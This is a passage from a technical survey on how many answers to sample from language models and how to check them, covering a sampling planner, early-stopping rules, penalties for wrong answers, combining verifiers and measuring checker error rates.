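Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses which models to sample, how many answers to draw and how strictly to check them. Iyengar tested it on public data from seven benchmarks, covering 26 models and 175 software agents. In the main tests, SPLIT learned from half the tasks, usually with 32 samples each, and planned for the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with the best choice in hindsight. The MATH test used real answers but a simulated checker, with t at 90% and f averaging 10%.

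| Method | MATH, simulated checker | CodeContests, public tests |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Sample all models equally | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| Use the most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.8 | 3.7 |

In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 points of the best choice, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model failed on MATH because one sample from Llama-3-70B used about eight times as much of the budget as one from Llama-3-8B. With a budget equal to four Llama-3-8B samples, that rule could not draw any samples, while SPLIT drew three from the 8B model and solved 36% of the problems. On CodeContests, SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest model was not statistically significant.

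Mixing models helps less than you would expect from their separate success rates, because the models tend to fail on the same problems. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MATH, a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 points from mixing, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

A fixed threshold also worked poorly for the software agent described earlier, whose resolve rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a judge filtered a single attempt. Averaged over 1 to 16 attempts, a threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6 points and no filter lost 3.6. SPLIT lost 0.3 points when it let the judge's error rates vary by issue, but 2.4 when it used the same rates for every issue. A version that automatically chose between the two lost 0.6.

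SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but most of that error affected all options alike. But the pilot has to match the later work. When Iyengar used only the oldest of the 175 agents as a small pilot, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones. The tests with repeated runs of one agent stopped at 16 attempts per issue, so they don't show how well SPLIT would choose among hundreds.

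### Stopping early

With an accept/reject checker, the user can stop at the first accepted answer without losing accuracy. On a task with a 1% success rate and a perfect checker, a user willing to draw up to 300 samples would need 95 on average. Drawing in batches of 20 is faster but would raise the average to 104.

The savings across a benchmark are smaller because tasks with no accepted answer still use all their allotted samples. On CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted answer used 5% to 25% less compute and solved about as many tasks. Using the saved compute on tasks that still had no accepted answer, and updating the allocation during the run, raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

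A numerical score has no natural stopping point, but the user can set one from the price of a sample. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat sampling as a classic problem in which each draw costs money and the player keeps the best prize. The best rule is to stop once the top score reaches a threshold τ, chosen so that

average of max(0, new score − τ) = price of one sample

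If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and each sample carries a penalty of 0.01, the threshold τ is 4.6. One answer in 100 scores that high, so the user draws 100 on average. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold as the scores come in. In their tests on conversational prompts, this method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers.

That rule maximizes the judge's score, so it doesn't protect against a judge that overrates wrong answers. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule for this problem. They separate the scores into two bell curves and assume the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, accuracy falls steadily with N and the rule never stops the sampling. They found such cases rare.

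Stopping is harder to analyze when the model sees the verdicts and adapts to them. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, limit the chance that the first accepted answer is wrong, however the model uses the feedback. Their method needs labeled records of past runs and treats each decision as a bet:

1. It mixes the new answer's recent scores with those of wrong answers from the same round of past runs, giving m candidates in all.
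2. It divides a stake of 1 among the candidates, betting on which one is new.
3. The bet pays m times the amount placed on the new answer.

If the new answer is wrong, nothing distinguishes it from the others, and the bet returns at most 1 on average. A large payout is therefore evidence that the answer is correct.

The payout cannot exceed m, so long runs need many labels. With a 5% error limit spread evenly over 300 rounds, accepting one answer requires a payout of 6,000, and therefore almost 6,000 wrong answers on record for that round. Hegazy and colleagues use more labeled runs to find a less cautious schedule. The 5% limit applies to all runs, including those that accept nothing, so if only a tenth of runs accept an answer, half of the accepted answers could be wrong.

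### When wrong answers are costly

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but a hidden bug can do more harm than an unsolved task. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and submitting nothing is worth 0. With a = t·p and b = f·(1 − p), the expected value on one task is

(a − c·b) / (a + b) · (1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ)

The second factor rises with N and the first doesn't depend on it, so the value rises steadily with N if a is greater than c·b and falls steadily if a is smaller. For one task with known rates, the best choice is therefore either to draw nothing or to continue until the checker accepts an answer. A price per sample doesn't change this, because the next draw is worth the same after 300 rejections as at the start.

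Sampling is worthwhile only if precision, the fraction of accepted answers that are correct, exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the benefit of accepting a correct one. If c is 4, precision must exceed 80%. When only 1 in 300 samples is correct, this requires f, the fraction of wrong answers the checker accepts, to be below 0.084%, even if the checker accepts every correct answer.

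A finite best N arises when the user faces a mixture of tasks and can't tell which are hard. An example is the simplified model described earlier, with easy tasks, hard tasks and a checker that accepts a quarter of wrong answers. If 58% of tasks are easy, as Stroebl and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the formula gives these average values per task:

| Cost of a wrong answer | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 10 samples | No limit |
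|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

The first two draws yield nearly all the value on easy tasks, while the losses on hard tasks keep growing with more draws. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. If each draw costs 1, the third loses money on average.

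Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly by drawing 200 programs per HumanEval task and submitting the first that passed the original tests. They repeated this 1,000 times with the programs in random order, using penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for submitting a wrong program. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on samples was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared.

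The best limit on the number of samples varied more across models when the penalty for a wrong answer was lower. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, whose accepted programs lost reliability only slowly. GPT-4o gained little from more samples at any penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of samples was zero. In the simplified model, this was true for almost every language model at a penalty of 10.

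These limits are specific to HumanEval's weak tests. With an f of zero, the value rises with N at any cost.

Wrong answers can also do harm in training data. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected mathematics solutions. Drawing two samples per problem raised its average score on five benchmarks from 17.9 to 21.7. Drawing 16 samples produced three times as many pairs but raised the score only to 20.7. The researchers attribute the lower score to lucky guesses among the accepted solutions.

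### Combining checks

If two checks each accept 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept lowers f to 0.01%. Shared blind spots can remove most of this gain. If the checks' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of ρ, the combined rate is

f₁·f₂ + ρ·√(f₁·(1 − f₁)·f₂·(1 − f₂))

If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the rate at which both accept a wrong answer rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.5%. On a task with a 1% success rate, the precision ceiling would be 99% with independent errors, 90% with a correlation of 0.1 and 67% with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 50% for one check alone. These figures assume that neither check rejects a correct answer. If each independently rejects 10% of correct answers, t, the share of correct answers that pass both, falls to 81%.

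Multiplying two separately measured rates is therefore unsafe. The user should run the second check on wrong answers that the first has accepted. If the first accepts 100 of 10,000 wrong answers, an independent second check with an f of 1% would accept about one of those 100. If the second check instead accepts 50 of them, it adds little.

Checks that examine different things, such as hidden tests and a review of the agent's trajectory, are more likely to fail on different answers.

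### Showing that a checker rarely errs

A checker that accepts none of m wrong answers may still have an f above zero. The probability of no acceptances is (1 − f)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/m, so f is at most about 3/m with 95% confidence. Showing that f is below 1% takes about 300 wrong answers, and below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the checker accepts one wrong answer, the bound rises to about 4.7/m, and showing that f is below 0.01% takes about 47,000.

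When the task is hard, labeling this many answers takes less work than it might seem. Nearly all samples are wrong, and only those the checker accepts need careful review, since a rejected answer can't be a false acceptance. At a success rate of 1/300, 30,000 samples contain about 100 correct answers, so the answers to review are at most those 100 plus any wrong ones the checker accepts. Measuring t is harder because it requires finding correct answers among the many rejected ones.

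The labels have to be reliable, because a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the checker will miss false acceptances.

Pooling tasks makes it easier to collect 30,000 wrong answers, but it gives only the average f across tasks. An average of 0.01% could mean that f is 1% on one task in 100, which is far too high for hundreds of samples, and zero on the rest. Confidence that a proof checker's rate is this low comes mainly from its small kernel and from independent reimplementations, since nobody could establish such a rate by counting errors on each theorem.

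### Choosing N from a measured curve

Another approach is to measure accuracy at many values of N and choose the N with the highest accuracy. But the highest point on a measured curve is partly luck, and a separate 95% interval for each N doesn't account for choosing that point. The user needs a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once.

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated what such a band costs. On 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 6,400 answers are enough for an unbiased estimate at every N up to 64. A standard fixed design needs 192,000 answers to certify the whole curve to within 3.1 points with 95% confidence. Their method needed 79,133, which reduced the cost from $4.61 to $1.91.

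The method needs fewer answers because it samples every question equally often. Much of the variation in a benchmark score comes from some questions being harder than others, which doesn't matter if the list of questions is fixed. The method draws two separate batches per question in each pair of rounds and uses the difference between them to estimate the remaining noise. It stops measuring each N once the interval for that N's score is narrow enough.

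A wrong answer that appears with probability q per draw and outscores everything else is selected in a fraction of about N·q of batches when q is small. Ruling out such answers to within a margin of ε takes on the order of N/ε samples, whatever the data look like. For N = 300 and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 30,000 samples, not counting any needed to reduce ordinary noise.

Sarkar and Baichoo also examined 185 stored sets of answers, each scored by a reward model or another judge. The median curve came within 3.1 points of its best value by N = 10, and 174 of the 185 curves did so by N = 64. Each question had only 100 stored answers, so results for larger N reused the same answers. In the MMLU-Pro test, coverage rose from 73.6% with one sample to 96.0% with 64. Accuracy rose only to 76.7% when answers were selected by the model's own average token probability, and to 78.7%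 with majority voting.

A band for a fixed list of questions doesn't automatically apply to new ones. Under Sarkar and Baichoo's correction, extending a band from 100 questions to others from the same source would widen it by about 20 points on each side. Keeping the extra margin to three points would take over 4,000 questions. Testing more questions is therefore often more useful than drawing more answers to the same ones.

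The table suggests what to measure first for each kind of scorer.

| Scorer | What usually limits N | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The model's success rate and the budget | Whether the formal statement matches the problem |
| Compiler or schema validator | Valid but wrong answers, after a few samples | The share of valid answers that are correct |
| Independently written tests | Wrong programs that pass on hard tasks | How many accepted programs are wrong on close reading |
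| Model-written tests | Misreadings shared by tests and programs | How often the expected outputs are wrong |
| Running time | Timing noise and programs that exploit the timer | The winner's speed in a fresh run, and its correctness |
| Model judge that accepts or rejects | A high false-acceptance rate | f on wrong answers from the model in use |
| Reward model, highest score | Wrong answers with the very highest scores | Accuracy at several values of N, up to the one planned |
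| Majority vote | Tasks where the most common answer is wrong | How often the most common answer is correct |
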